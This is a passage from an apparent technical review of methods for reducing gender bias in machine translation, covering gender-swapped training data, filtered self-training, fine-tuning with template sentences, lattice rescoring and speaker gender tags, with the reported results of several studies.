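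For example, *ψ* might be 10 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 0.1 when it does not. Zmigrod and colleagues set *α* to about 2.7. Once *ingeniero* has become feminine, leaving *alemán* masculine scores 2.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, and making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the adjective becomes feminine too.

To test the method, native speakers swapped the gender of one person by hand in 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. The program produced the right word forms 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun it was told to change. These figures are inflated because many words don't need to change. The model found only about 74% of the tags that had to switch in Spanish and about 62% in Hebrew.

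Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences each in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with and without swapped copies. They measured the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases, such as *el ingeniero bueno* and *la ingeniera buena* ("the good engineer"). The swapped copies reduced the gap by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Naive swapping reduced it in only some of the languages and damaged the grammar. It led the Spanish model to give the ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* a higher probability than *el ingeniero bueno*.

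None of this involved translation, where it matters more that the method does not identify which words refer to the same person. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it can make *ingeniero* feminine and leave *escritor* masculine. For sentences about several people, Zmigrod and colleagues generated every combination of genders. In parallel text, each combination would also need an English sentence with the same people's genders changed. Saunders and Byrne considered a robust scheme of this kind beyond the scope of their work, and Savoldi and colleagues judged in their 2021 review that the method is viable only for simple constructions with one person.

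People can reliably swap the gender in both a sentence and its translation. For the test set *MT-GenEval* (2022), annotators rewrote each source passage by hand with the other gender, and translators were told to change only the parts of the translation related to gender. Rewriting by hand is practical for a test set but not for millions of training sentences, and scripts still make many mistakes. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese language models, found errors in 25.5% of a sample of 200 sentences that a script had swapped.

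### Swapping both sides of a sentence pair

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) of Microsoft adapted the method to parallel text by restricting it to simple sentences. They searched the training data of their English-Spanish, English-French and English-Italian systems for English sentences of at most 20 words with exactly one gendered pronoun, one occupation and no proper nouns. They used a simple rule to swap the gender of the English pronoun, and the Markov random field to swap the gender of the Spanish, French or Italian occupation.

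The second step needed several fixes. The model rarely marked French and Italian articles for change, so the team added a rule for them. The inflection program often left the occupation itself unchanged, so they looked up nouns and articles in a dictionary instead. They also wrote rules for contractions, such as changing Spanish *de el* to *del*.

They kept the original sentence pairs alongside the swapped ones, with at most ten examples per occupation before swapping. This produced 413 pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian, whereas they had first trained the systems on 35 to 135 million pairs. They then continued training, or fine-tuned, the systems on the small sets. Some versions also received a few hundred random pairs from the original data, to preserve general quality, and 388 template sentences that Saunders and Byrne wrote about occupations.

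| Language and fine-tuning data | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish: none | 55.8% | 18.3 | 17.9 | – |
| Spanish: swapped set | 77.2% | −4.4 | 16.9 | −0.3 to 0 |
| Spanish: swapped, random and template | 78.8% | −4.5 | 14.3 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| French: none | 53.5% | 10.3 | 30.8 | – |
| French: swapped set | 70.6% | −7.6 | 22.0 | −0.3 to 0 |
| French: swapped, random and template | 75.1% | −7.1 | 18.9 | −0.4 to −0.3 |
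| Italian: none | 41.2% | 32.2 | 16.9 | – |
| Italian: swapped set | 57.3% | 4.4 | 8.2 | −0.2 to 0 |
| Italian: swapped, random and template | 60.2% | −0.2 | 9.6 | −0.3 to −0.1 |

The BLEU column gives the range over two to four test sets per language. Naik and colleagues report that all three kinds of data together raised gender accuracy by 23 points for Spanish, 21.6 for French and 19 for Italian. The swapped set alone raised it by 21.4, 17.1 and 16.1 points. The template sentences alone did about as well in Spanish and Italian and better in French, so the main advantage of the swapped data was a smaller drop in BLEU.

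The swapped set improved accuracy more than it reduced stereotyping. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 92.3% on pro-stereotypical sentences and from 52.0% to 75.4% on anti-stereotypical ones, so the gap between them narrowed only from 17.9 to 16.9 points.

The French systems also began to translate "she" as *il* ("he"), which the original system did not do. Naik and colleagues traced this error to faulty pairs in the swapped data. In "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", "He" and "the reporter" refer to different people. The program changed "He" to "She" in English but made the reporter female in French, leaving *il* at the start of the sentence. In another pair, the English had "she pays nothing", while the French had *la cliente* ("the female client") followed by *il ne paie rien* ("he pays nothing"). The Spanish and Italian systems probably did not develop this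 error because those languages often omit subject pronouns.

WinoMT misses this error because it scores only one person per sentence. It scored a French translation of "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car" as correct, even though the translation made both people female and used *il* for "she". In all three languages, Naik and colleagues often saw both occupations take the gender of the pronoun. They suspect the systems had learned to copy the gender of any pronoun in the sentence rather than work out whom it refers to.

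### When a biased system translates its own training data

To avoid the grammatical repairs, a program can swap the genders in the English sentence, which is easy, and an existing translation system can translate the result. Naik and colleagues tried this and found the data inferior, possibly because the translation system had the same bias they wanted to remove. Given "The engineer finished her work", a biased system may write *El ingeniero terminó su trabajo*. Adding that pair to the training data gives the system another example of a woman engineer with a masculine noun.

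To measure how a system's own translations affect it without any gender swapping, Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned systems on English sentences with gendered words, paired with either the original translations from the training data or the system's own translations. ΔG was higher with the system's own translations in all three languages: 20.0 instead of 15.9 in German, 31.6 instead of 24.3 in Spanish and 23.0 instead of 12.2 in Hebrew. Swapping the genders in the English sentences before translating them brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

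Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, also had a system translate its own training data, but they threw away the translations in which the bias might show. They do not swap any genders. Instead, they look for real English sentences about women and men, which avoids the artificial pairs that misled the French systems. The procedure has these steps:

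1. Train an initial system on ordinary parallel data.
2. Collect English sentences that have at least one feminine pronoun and no masculine pronouns or other masculine words from a list, and collect masculine sentences in the same way.
3. Translate them with the initial system.
4. Analyse the grammar of the translations, and discard any translation of a feminine sentence that contains a masculine word, and vice versa.
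5. Cut the larger set down to the size of the smaller, add both to the original data, and train a new system from scratch.

For example, the initial German system translated a sentence about a passenger and "her phone" using *er* ("he") and *sein Telefon* ("his phone"), so the filter removed it. The filter is deliberately crude, and it also removed a correct translation of "She had her share of sorrows that money could not comfort" because *Anteil* ("share") is a masculine noun. In French, Italian and Hebrew, which have no neuter, the filter keeps a sentence about a woman only if its translation has no masculine words, even for objects.

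Only 2–25% of the sentences passed the filter. Choubey and colleagues checked a sample of 100 German translations and found none with the wrong gender among those the filter kept, but 86% of the feminine sentences were correct translations that it discarded. This loss is acceptable because English text without translations is plentiful. For German, 428,000 feminine sentences remained out of 1.8 million.

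They tested the method on translation from English into five languages. For comparison, they also trained systems on the same number of randomly chosen sentences with unfiltered translations. They measured ΔR, which is recall for masculine people minus recall for feminine people, so the aim is again zero.

| Target language | Accuracy: baseline | Unfiltered | Filtered | ΔR: baseline | Filtered | BLEU: baseline | Filtered |
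|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5% | 78.7% | 85.4% | 18.8 | −0.3 | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| French | 66.2% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 13.3 | 10.2 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Hebrew | 47.5% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 30.9 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| Italian | 38.8% | 39.4% | 50.0% | 50.9 | 41.3 | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Russian | 34.1% | 33.3% | 39.0% | 46.6 | 47.8 | 25.7 | 26.6 |

Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.8% with the selected sentences but only to 52.7% with the random ones, so adding more machine-translated text was not enough by itself. Adding only the sentences about women gave nearly the same accuracy as adding both sets, while adding only the sentences about men left accuracy close to the baseline. Hard-debiased embeddings, which Choubey and colleagues tested on the same baseline, raised average accuracy by 0.1 points.

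Human judges confirmed the improvement in German, from 79% to 93% correct, and in Italian, from 50% to 65%. In Russian they found no significant change, with 80% correct before and 79% after. Both figures are more than twice the automatic ones, so the five-point gain in the automatic scores is doubtful. On the more natural sentences of MuST-SHE, accuracy for women rose from 32.5% to 41.9% in Italian but only from 57.5% to 60.9% in French, where accuracy for men fell by about a point.

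The method's main limit is that a system can learn only from translations it already gets right. If it never produces the feminine form of an occupation, no translations with that form can pass the filter. This may be one reason for the tiny gain in Hebrew, where the initial system was trained on only 180,000 sentence pairs and only 29,000 feminine sentences passed the filter.

### Training data written by LLMs

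LLMs can also generate balanced sentences. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, had GPT-4 write English sentences that mention a man and a woman and then refer to one of them with a pronoun. They checked and edited the sentences by hand, then used Google Translate and human editors to produce versions in six genderless languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. People wrote another 514 sentences. The aim was to improve translation into English, whereas the studies above deal with translation from English. The sentences are new rather than gender-swapped copies of existing ones.

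They fine-tuned mBART-50, an open translation model, on 5,430 examples made by varying 1,810 of the sentences. The fine-tuned model chose the right pronoun in 87.6% of the test sentences, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts only "one" as correct when the source does not reveal which person the pronoun refers to, as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy." Only the fine-tuned model had learned this unusual convention. On sentences where the context does identify the person, GPT-4 was slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also slightly lowered general translation quality, from a BLEU score of 0.15 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

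An LLM that writes training data can add its own bias to it. In Zahraei and Emami's sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 preferred masculine pronouns by a factor of four to six, which is one reason human checking matters. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) used a GPT model to add masculine and feminine alternatives to existing sentence pairs, and found that the same model strongly favoured masculine forms when it translated by itself. Asking for both forms avoids that preference, but the edits must still be complete. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), LLMs rewrote sentences in several languages to change their topic, and in Swahili they often left part of the old topic in place. A gender swap with the same fault would produce pairs like the one in which *la cliente* becomes *il*.

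## Can a few hundred balanced sentences correct a trained system?

Swapping genders throughout a large training set is difficult, and a biased system that translates the swapped sentences can reintroduce the bias. Saunders and Byrne instead took translation systems that were already trained and briefly fine-tuned them on 388 short sentences, in which every occupation occurs once with a man and once with a woman. This took minutes on a single graphics processor and raised gender accuracy far more than fine-tuning on a large gender-swapped set did. But it made the systems worse at translating ordinary text, and later tests suggest that they learned a cruder rule than their scores imply.

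### One template and 194 occupations

Developers often adapt a general translation system to a field such as law by fine-tuning it on a small collection of legal texts. Saunders and Byrne treated reducing gender bias as the same kind of adaptation. They fine-tuned on 388 sentences of the form "The [profession] finished [his/her] work", with a "his" and a "her" version for each of 194 occupations from US labour statistics. "The trainer finished her work" becomes *Die Trainerin beendete ihre Arbeit* in German, and the version with "his" becomes *Der Trainer beendete seine Arbeit*. They translated the sentences by machine and then checked them by hand, which would not be feasible for millions of sentences.

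For comparison, they fine-tuned the same systems on a swapped set, made up of all the training sentences with words like "he" or "woman" plus gender-swapped copies that the system had translated itself. The German set had about four million sentence pairs.

| English-German system | BLEU | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Masculine outputs per feminine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.7 | 60.1% | 18.6 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
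| Swapped set | 42.5 | 64.0% | 12.6 | 12.4 | 2.7 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 40.8 | 78.3% | −0.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 388 sentences, trained to convergence | 36.5 | 85.3% | −3.2 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| 388 sentences with elastic weight consolidation | 42.2 | 74.2% | 2.2 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Baseline output rescored by the converged system | 42.5 | 81.7% | −2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The last two rows are attempts to keep the gain in accuracy without the loss in BLEU. In Spanish and Hebrew, the same methods gave these results:

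| System | Spanish: BLEU | Accuracy | ΔS | Hebrew: BLEU | Accuracy | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.8 | 49.6% | 2.0 | 23.8 | 51.3% | 26.4 |
| Swapped set | 27.7 | 52.8% | 1.9 | 23.8 | 48.3% | 24.0 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 26.7 | 68.6% | −8.7 | 22.9 | 65.7% | 20.2 |
| 388 sentences, trained to convergence | 25.3 | 72.4% | −3.9 | 22.5 | 72.6% | 21.0 |
| 388 sentences with elastic weight consolidation | 27.2 | 67.8% | −8.2 | 23.3 | 65.2% | 25.3 |
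| Baseline output rescored by the converged system | 27.7 | 68.4% | −8.0 | 23.6 | 63.8% | 12.9 |

The swapped set lowered Hebrew accuracy from 51.3% to 48.3%. The Hebrew system was trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs, so its own translations of the swapped sentences were probably poor training data. Where the swapped set did help, the swapping was not always the reason. Fine-tuning on the same real sentences without swapped copies gave 53.0% in Spanish and 53.6% in Hebrew, better than the swapped set in both languages. The swapped copies improved accuracy only in German, where it was 64.0% with them and 60.7% without.

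The 388 sentences raised accuracy by 14 to 19 points in all three languages, even when training stopped early. Their effect on stereotyping varied more. ΔS halved in German but stayed above 20 in Hebrew. In Spanish it became negative, so the system was now more accurate on people in jobs atypical of their gender than on people in typical ones. Saunders and Byrne regard a large negative value as no better than a large positive one.

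### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that the system also uses for all its other translations. The 388 sentences are short and nearly identical in structure, and none resembles a news report. An update that makes *die Trainerin* more probable can therefore worsen the translation of news reports without raising the training error, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Saunders and Byrne at first limited the loss of translation quality by stopping training when BLEU on a separate set of ordinary sentences had fallen by 5%. Training to convergence raised accuracy in German by another seven points but lowered BLEU by a further 4.3 points.

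Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the original system. The system then minimises

*L*′(*θ*) = *L*(*θ*) + *λ* Σ<sub>j</sub> *F*<sub>j</sub>(*θ*<sub>j</sub> − *θ*<sub>j</sub><sup>old</sup>)²

Here *L* is the usual training error on the 388 sentences, *θ*<sub>j</sub> is the current value of weight *j*, and *θ*<sub>j</sub><sup>old</sup> is its value before fine-tuning. *F*<sub>j</sub>, the Fisher information, estimates how much the system's performance on its original data depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the overall strength of the penalty.

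Suppose *λ* is 1 and two weights have *F* values of 10 and 0.1. Changing the first weight by 0.2 adds a penalty of 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, while changing the second by the same amount adds only 0.004. Fine-tuning will therefore mostly change weights like the second, which matter little for ordinary translation.

In German, EWC reduced the BLEU loss from 1.9 points to 0.5 but lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 74.2%. In Spanish and Hebrew, it recovered about half of the lost BLEU and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

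Naik and colleagues repeated the experiment in Spanish, French and Italian, and found a simpler way to reduce the loss of translation quality, by mixing the 388 sentences with 200 to 500 random pairs from the original training data. The average loss of BLEU shrank from about 0.5 points to 0.1 in Spanish and from 1 point to 0.4 in French, and became a small gain in Italian. Accuracy fell by only one point in Spanish and Italian, but by six points in French, from 78.2% to 72.2%.

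Forgetting also affects LLMs, where it can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions about gender. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open LLM, on a million Spanish-English sentence pairs. Its average score on general tests such as mathematics and coding fell by 11.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning but by only 1.7 with EWC. When instructed to use the opposite gender forms from those the source suggested, the model did so for only 17.8% of the sentences after ordinary fine-tuning, more than 30 points lower than before, and EWC helped little.

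Scholz and colleagues suggest that training on translations barely changes the weights behind mathematics but constantly changes those behind gender in translation, so the penalty cannot keep the gender weights from changing. This is a hypothesis, because they did not measure how far individual weights moved. Mixing 800 examples of the gender task into the training data worked much better and raised the figure to 77.9%. However, the benefit seems to depend on the exact wording of the instruction. With examples of both gender and formality control mixed in, the model's average score for following instructions about gender, formality and length was 67.0. With differently worded instructions in the training examples, it was 33.7, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

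### From *der Arzt* to *die Ärztin*

Lattice rescoring avoids forgetting by using two systems. The original system writes the translation, and the fine-tuned system may change only the gender of its words. For "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy", it works as follows:

1. The original system translates the sentence and writes *der Arzt* for "the doctor".
2. A program looks up each German word in a list of gender variants. *Der* can stay or become *die*, and *Arzt* can stay or become *Ärztin*.
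3. The program combines these options into a lattice, a compact network in which every path is a possible translation.
4. The fine-tuned system calculates how probable each path is as a translation of the English sentence, and the most probable path becomes the output.

With invented probabilities, and looking only at the words for "the doctor", the two systems might compare like this:

| Path | Original system | Fine-tuned system |
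|---|---|---|
| *der Arzt* | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| *die Ärztin* | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| *die Arzt* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *der Ärztin* | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The fine-tuned system chooses *die Ärztin*. The list of variants is made without checking agreement, so it also includes *die Arzt*, but a system trained on German gives such combinations a low probability.

During rescoring, the fine-tuned system does not generate its own translation, so it cannot drop a clause or choose a worse verb, even if fine-tuning has made it worse at translating. The converged German system could therefore be used safely, although it scored only 36.5 BLEU by itself. Rescoring the baseline's translations with it gave 42.5 BLEU and 81.7% gender accuracy. Rescoring kept about 85% of the converged system's gain in accuracy in German and 82% in Spanish, but only 58% in Hebrew. Saunders and Byrne attribute the Hebrew result to the weak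 baseline. If the baseline's translation does not contain the right noun in either gender, the lattice cannot contain it.

The method needs only the text of a translation, so it also works on systems whose weights and training data are secret. Saunders and Byrne applied it to the translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial systems in 2019:

| Gender accuracy before and after rescoring | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
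|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1% → 82.0% | 47.3% → 65.8% | 48.1% → 63.9% |
| Google Translate | 59.4% → 80.0% | 53.1% → 68.9% | 53.7% → 64.6% |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4% → 81.8% | 59.4% → 71.1% | 50.5% → 62.8% |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6% → 78.4% | 45.6% → 66.0% | 46.6% → 62.5% |

Rescoring almost eliminated the strong stereotyping in Microsoft's German translations, reducing ΔS from 30.2 to 4.0. The German systems had been up to 25.5 points apart and ended within 3.6 points of each other, which suggests that the rescoring system and the list of variants now limit the results. The experiment tested only WinoMT sentences, so there are no BLEU scores to show how rescoring would affect these companies' translations of ordinary text.

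### What the systems learned

The 388 sentences share many occupations with WinoMT, so the systems might have memorised words like *Ärztin*. To test this, Saunders and Byrne removed every sentence whose occupation occurs in WinoMT, which left 216, and added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to 388. Accuracy on WinoMT was then 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew.

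Memorising the tested occupations can't explain the whole improvement. When the balanced sentences shared no occupations with the test set, about 60% of the German gain and three-quarters of the Spanish gain remained. In Hebrew only about a third remained, so vocabulary seems to have mattered more there.

WinoMT does not distinguish systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to from systems that use the shortcut Naik and colleagues suspected, which is to give everyone in a sentence the gender of any pronoun in it. Both methods can get a perfect score. These systems could just as well have learned the shortcut, because every training sentence had only one person and one pronoun.

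There is good evidence that the systems tended to apply a pronoun's gender to other people in the sentence as well. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) reports that the share of people given the gender of a pronoun that did not refer to them rose by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish. The translation company RWS found a similar effect in its own systems, described in *Reducing gender bias in Neural MT with fine-tuning* (Olsen, 2021). Accuracy rose and BLEU did not change, but the share of sentences in which both people were translated as women doubled in German and rose more than sixfold in Spanish.

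The gains also shrink on more natural text. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, fine-tuned the multilingual system SMaLL-100 on the 388 English-German sentences. Its accuracy in German rose from 57.4% to 78.0% on WinoMT, but only from 54.7% to 58.7% on MT-GenEval, whose sentences come from Wikipedia. MT-GenEval's scoring is strict, since a translation counts as correct only if it contains words specific to the right gender and none specific to the wrong one. Even so, a gain of 4 points instead of about 20 suggests that much of the improvement is confined to sentences about occupations that resemble the training template.

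Lee and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the system on ordinary sentence pairs that mention either men or women. They added a term to the training error that makes the encoder's vectors more similar for sentences of the same gender and less similar for sentences of different genders. This increases the gender information in the encoder, whereas the debiasing methods of 2016 and 2019 tried to remove it. German accuracy reached 84.7% on WinoMT and 67.7% on MT-GenEval, with no loss of translation quality. Although they fine-tuned the system only on German, its average accuracy in the other nine WinoMT languages rose from 45.0% to 65.5%, compared with 52.7% after fine-tuning on the 388 sentences.

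Changing less of the network seems to bring less benefit. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned only the embeddings of the OPUS-MT system on sentences of the form "She is the [profession]". When they also added whole job titles to the vocabulary, German accuracy rose from 62.2% to 67.8% and ΔG fell from 9.6 to 1.1, but ΔS rose from 12.5 to 21.7 and BLEU fell by 2.3 points. Fine-tuning the embeddings without the new vocabulary left BLEU at a similar level but also increased stereotyping in German and Spanish.

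### Balanced biographies

Real sentences offer far more variety than a template. Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, took English-Spanish sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies, roughly 47,000 about men and 27,000 about women. They discarded the surplus about men, which left 54,000 pairs, and used these to fine-tune a system trained on two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament.

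The biographies would be useful training data even if they had no effect on gender bias, so a second baseline was trained on both collections from the start.

| English-Spanish system | BLEU | Gender accuracy | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament data only | 26.9 | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Both collections from the start | 28.4 | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.5 | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
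| Fine-tuned on both collections | 28.7 | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

This approach avoided the forgetting that the 388 sentences caused, and BLEU rose. But gender accuracy improved by only about three points, and almost all of the gain was for people whose gender matched the stereotype for their job. The gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences grew from 9.2 points in the first system to 21.8 in the last.

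The likely reason is that equal numbers of men and women overall do not give equal numbers in each occupation. If most of the singers in the biographies are women and most of the engineers are men, a system trained on them still learns the stereotype, even though the data contain as many women as men. Costa-jussà and de Jorge acknowledge that balancing the occupations would be the next step. The 388 sentences have this balance by design.

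The small gain may also be partly due to the particular system or data. When Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to English-German news data, keeping equal numbers of sentences about men and women, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 72.9% on WinoMT and by two points on MT-GenEval.

### Choosing a better candidate without retraining

A system may already generate a translation with the correct gender but not output it. During beam search, the decoder keeps several promising partial translations at each step, ends with a list of candidates, and normally outputs the most probable one. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) changed only how the system produces this list and chooses from it, not the system's weights.

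An ordinary list of candidate translations often contains little variety in gender. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", the four best German candidates differed in the word for "client" and in the pronoun, but all of them made the broker a man, *der Makler*. Saunders and colleagues therefore ran a second search that allowed only gender variants of the first translation, as in lattice rescoring, but used the original system to score them. One of the four new candidates made the broker a woman, *die Maklerin*.

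To choose among the candidate translations, another program works out whom the pronoun refers to. It then finds the German words for that person in each candidate and checks their gender. It selects the candidate with the most words of the right gender and breaks ties using the translation system's own probabilities.

| Gender accuracy | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable of 4 candidates | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
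| Chosen by gender from 4 ordinary candidates | 65.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Chosen by gender from 4 gender variants | 76.4% | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by gender from 20 ordinary candidates | 72.9% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Chosen by gender from 20 gender variants | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| 388 sentences with lattice rescoring, 20 candidates | 79.6% | 62.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, then chosen by gender | 83.6% | 73.9% | 62.9% |

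With 20 gender variants, the unchanged system was more accurate than the system corrected with 388 sentences in all three languages, and BLEU fell by no more than 0.1. The two approaches also work together, especially in Spanish. Both generating the variants and using the pronoun to choose among them are necessary, because taking the most probable variant left accuracy almost unchanged. Mistakes about whom the pronoun refers to lowered accuracy by only two to three points compared with using the correct answer.

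This method uses the pronoun to determine the gender of only the person it refers to. It gives no credit for changing the other person's gender, so it should be less prone to making everyone in the sentence a woman, but Saunders and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Their selection program finds and analyses the German words in much the same way as the WinoMT scorer. When both make the same mistake, a wrong translation counts as an improvement, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller than the reported one.

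Newer systems also choose among candidates, but usually by estimated overall quality, and these estimates can be gender-biased too. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 automatic methods of estimating quality without a reference translation. When the source gave no gender, most of the methods scored masculine translations higher than otherwise identical feminine ones. Most also made more errors on women than on men when the source gave the gender.

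To see how this affects the output, Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct, an LLM tuned for translation, write 50 candidates for each gender-ambiguous sentence, then used a quality estimator to pick one. Masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 points without this step, 46.8 with one estimator and 43.5 with another. Both estimators improved general quality but did little to reduce the masculine default. *FairQE* (2026) found that such estimators still favoured masculine translations of ambiguous sentences in most language pairs, and used a framework of several cooperating agents to bring the scores of masculine and feminine translations closer together.

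## Can the system be told which gender to use?

The English sentence "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* in French if the speaker is a man and *je suis heureuse* if the speaker is a woman. Training a system on balanced data does not show which form a particular speaker needs, but that information is often available elsewhere. A parliament keeps records of its members, for example, and users know their own gender. From 2018 on, researchers tried giving translation systems this information along with the text, first for whole sentences and then for single words. These methods can correct the gender a translation gives to a particular person, but they do not change a system's translations when nobody supplies the information.

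### A tag for the speaker

Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2018), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, used speeches from the European Parliament because they could look up the speakers. They put the speaker's gender in front of every English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...", and trained a system on the tagged sentences for each of ten target languages. In the training data, feminine forms that refer to the speaker, like *heureuse*, occur mostly with the tag FEMALE, so the tag makes the system more likely to produce them. Anyone who uses the system must also supply the speaker's gender as a tag.

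Women spoke roughly a third of the sentences. Vanmassenhove and colleagues expected the tag to help in five languages where adjectives or verbs can agree with the speaker's gender, and tested five others for comparison.

| Target language | Agrees with speaker? | BLEU without tag | BLEU with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | 37.82 | 39.26* |
| Italian | yes | 31.46 | 31.75* |
| Portuguese | yes | 36.11 | 36.33 |
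| Greek | yes | 31.38 | 31.54 |
| Spanish | yes | 42.47 | 42.28 |
| Danish | no | 36.69 | 37.00* |
| Dutch | no | 28.35 | 28.22 |
| German | no | 28.28 | 28.05 |
| Swedish | no | 35.42 | 35.19 |
| Finnish | no | 21.82 | 21.35* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences. Only French improved by more than a third of a point, and better gender agreement can't be the whole reason. BLEU rose by 1.22 points on sentences spoken by women, but it also rose by 1.13 on sentences spoken by men, where a system that defaults to masculine forms should already have chosen the right gender. The gap between women and men was larger in sentences containing "I", where the gain was 1.25 points for women and 0.66 for men.

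The tagged system also chose different words. Vanmassenhove and colleagues link this to research on how men and women speak. In the French data, *crois* ("believe") was the 303rd most frequent word among men and the 373rd among women, while the less assertive *pense* ("think") ranked about the same for both. A tag meant to correct an adjective's gender could therefore also make a woman sound less certain than she was.

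The study did not count gender errors, so it is unclear how often the system followed the tag. In one example, the system correctly changed *heureux* to *heureuse*, but in another it wrote the masculine *embarrassé* for a woman despite the tag.

The tag also requires someone to know the speaker's gender. In their 2021 review, Savoldi and colleagues advise against guessing it from first names, which can introduce new bias, and guessing from a voice has similar problems. They also describe an English-Arabic system whose developers applied grammatical rules to the reference translations to label the training sentences with the genders of speakers and listeners. A new sentence has no reference translation, so a person must still supply the gender.

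### A phrase in front of the sentence

Users of a commercial system cannot retrain it with tags, but they can add the information to the text they enter. Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) did this with Google Translate in *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*. To translate "I love you" as said by a woman to a man, they entered "She told him: I love you". The system has learned from ordinary text that "I" here refers to "she" and "you" to "him", so it can choose the matching Hebrew forms. A program then deletes the translation of the added phrase, which is easy because the phrase remained separate from the rest of the sentence in 99.8% of their examples.

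The method was tested on 1,244 sentences from a show by the American comedian Sarah Silverman, with the Hebrew subtitles as the reference translation. The correct phrase is "She said to them:", because a woman is speaking to an audience.

| Added phrase | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 18.67 |
| "He said:" | 19.20 |
| "He said to them:" | 19.50 |
| "I said:" | 19.84 |
| "I said to them:" | 20.23 |
| "She said:" | 20.80 |
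| "She said to them:" | 20.97 |

The correct phrase raised BLEU by 2.3 points, but phrases with the wrong gender also raised it. Moryossef and colleagues suspect that the word "said" leads the system to use more conversational language. The phrase "I said to them:" indicates that the audience is plural but doesn't specify anyone's gender. It scored 20.23 BLEU, so specifying the speaker's gender accounts for only about 0.7 of the 2.3 points.

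Their analysis of the Hebrew verbs is better evidence that the phrase affects gender. Without the phrase, Google Translate used feminine verbs with "I" far less often than the subtitles did. Adding "She said" brought the proportion much closer to the subtitles', though it was still lower.

The method was less reliable in other languages. Moryossef and colleagues translated one sentence into each of ten languages, once with "He said:" in front and once with "She said:". Both translations had the right gender in six languages, including Hebrew, French and Polish. Both were masculine in Portuguese, Russian and Catalan, and both were feminine in Czech.

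Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2022) extended the idea to people other than the speaker in *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?* They added a separate sentence stating, for example, which pronouns the nurse in the next sentence uses. They wrote 87 templates and tried them on WinoMT, one after another, until the person's gender in the translation matched the source. This raised the accuracy of the open system OPUS-MT in German from 60.6% to 82.1%.

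Most of that gain comes from the repeated attempts. The procedure retries a translation unless its gender already appears correct, so accuracy can hardly fall. When Sharma and colleagues instead averaged the results over all templates, accuracy was only 62.1%. Of the wrong translations, 54.6% were corrected by at least one template, but only 10.6% were corrected by every template. In Spanish, OPUS-MT's average accuracy was slightly lower with the added sentences than without them.

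A system can also be trained to use such descriptions. *MTCue* (2023) presents a dedicated system that accepts information about the speaker and the situation as free text, much as LLMs now accept instructions. One of its test sentences is "I just didn't want you to think you had to marry me", spoken by a woman. Polish has different expressions for marrying a woman and marrying a man. MTCue correctly chose the one for marrying a woman, while the baseline chose the other.

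### Why one tag is not enough for two people

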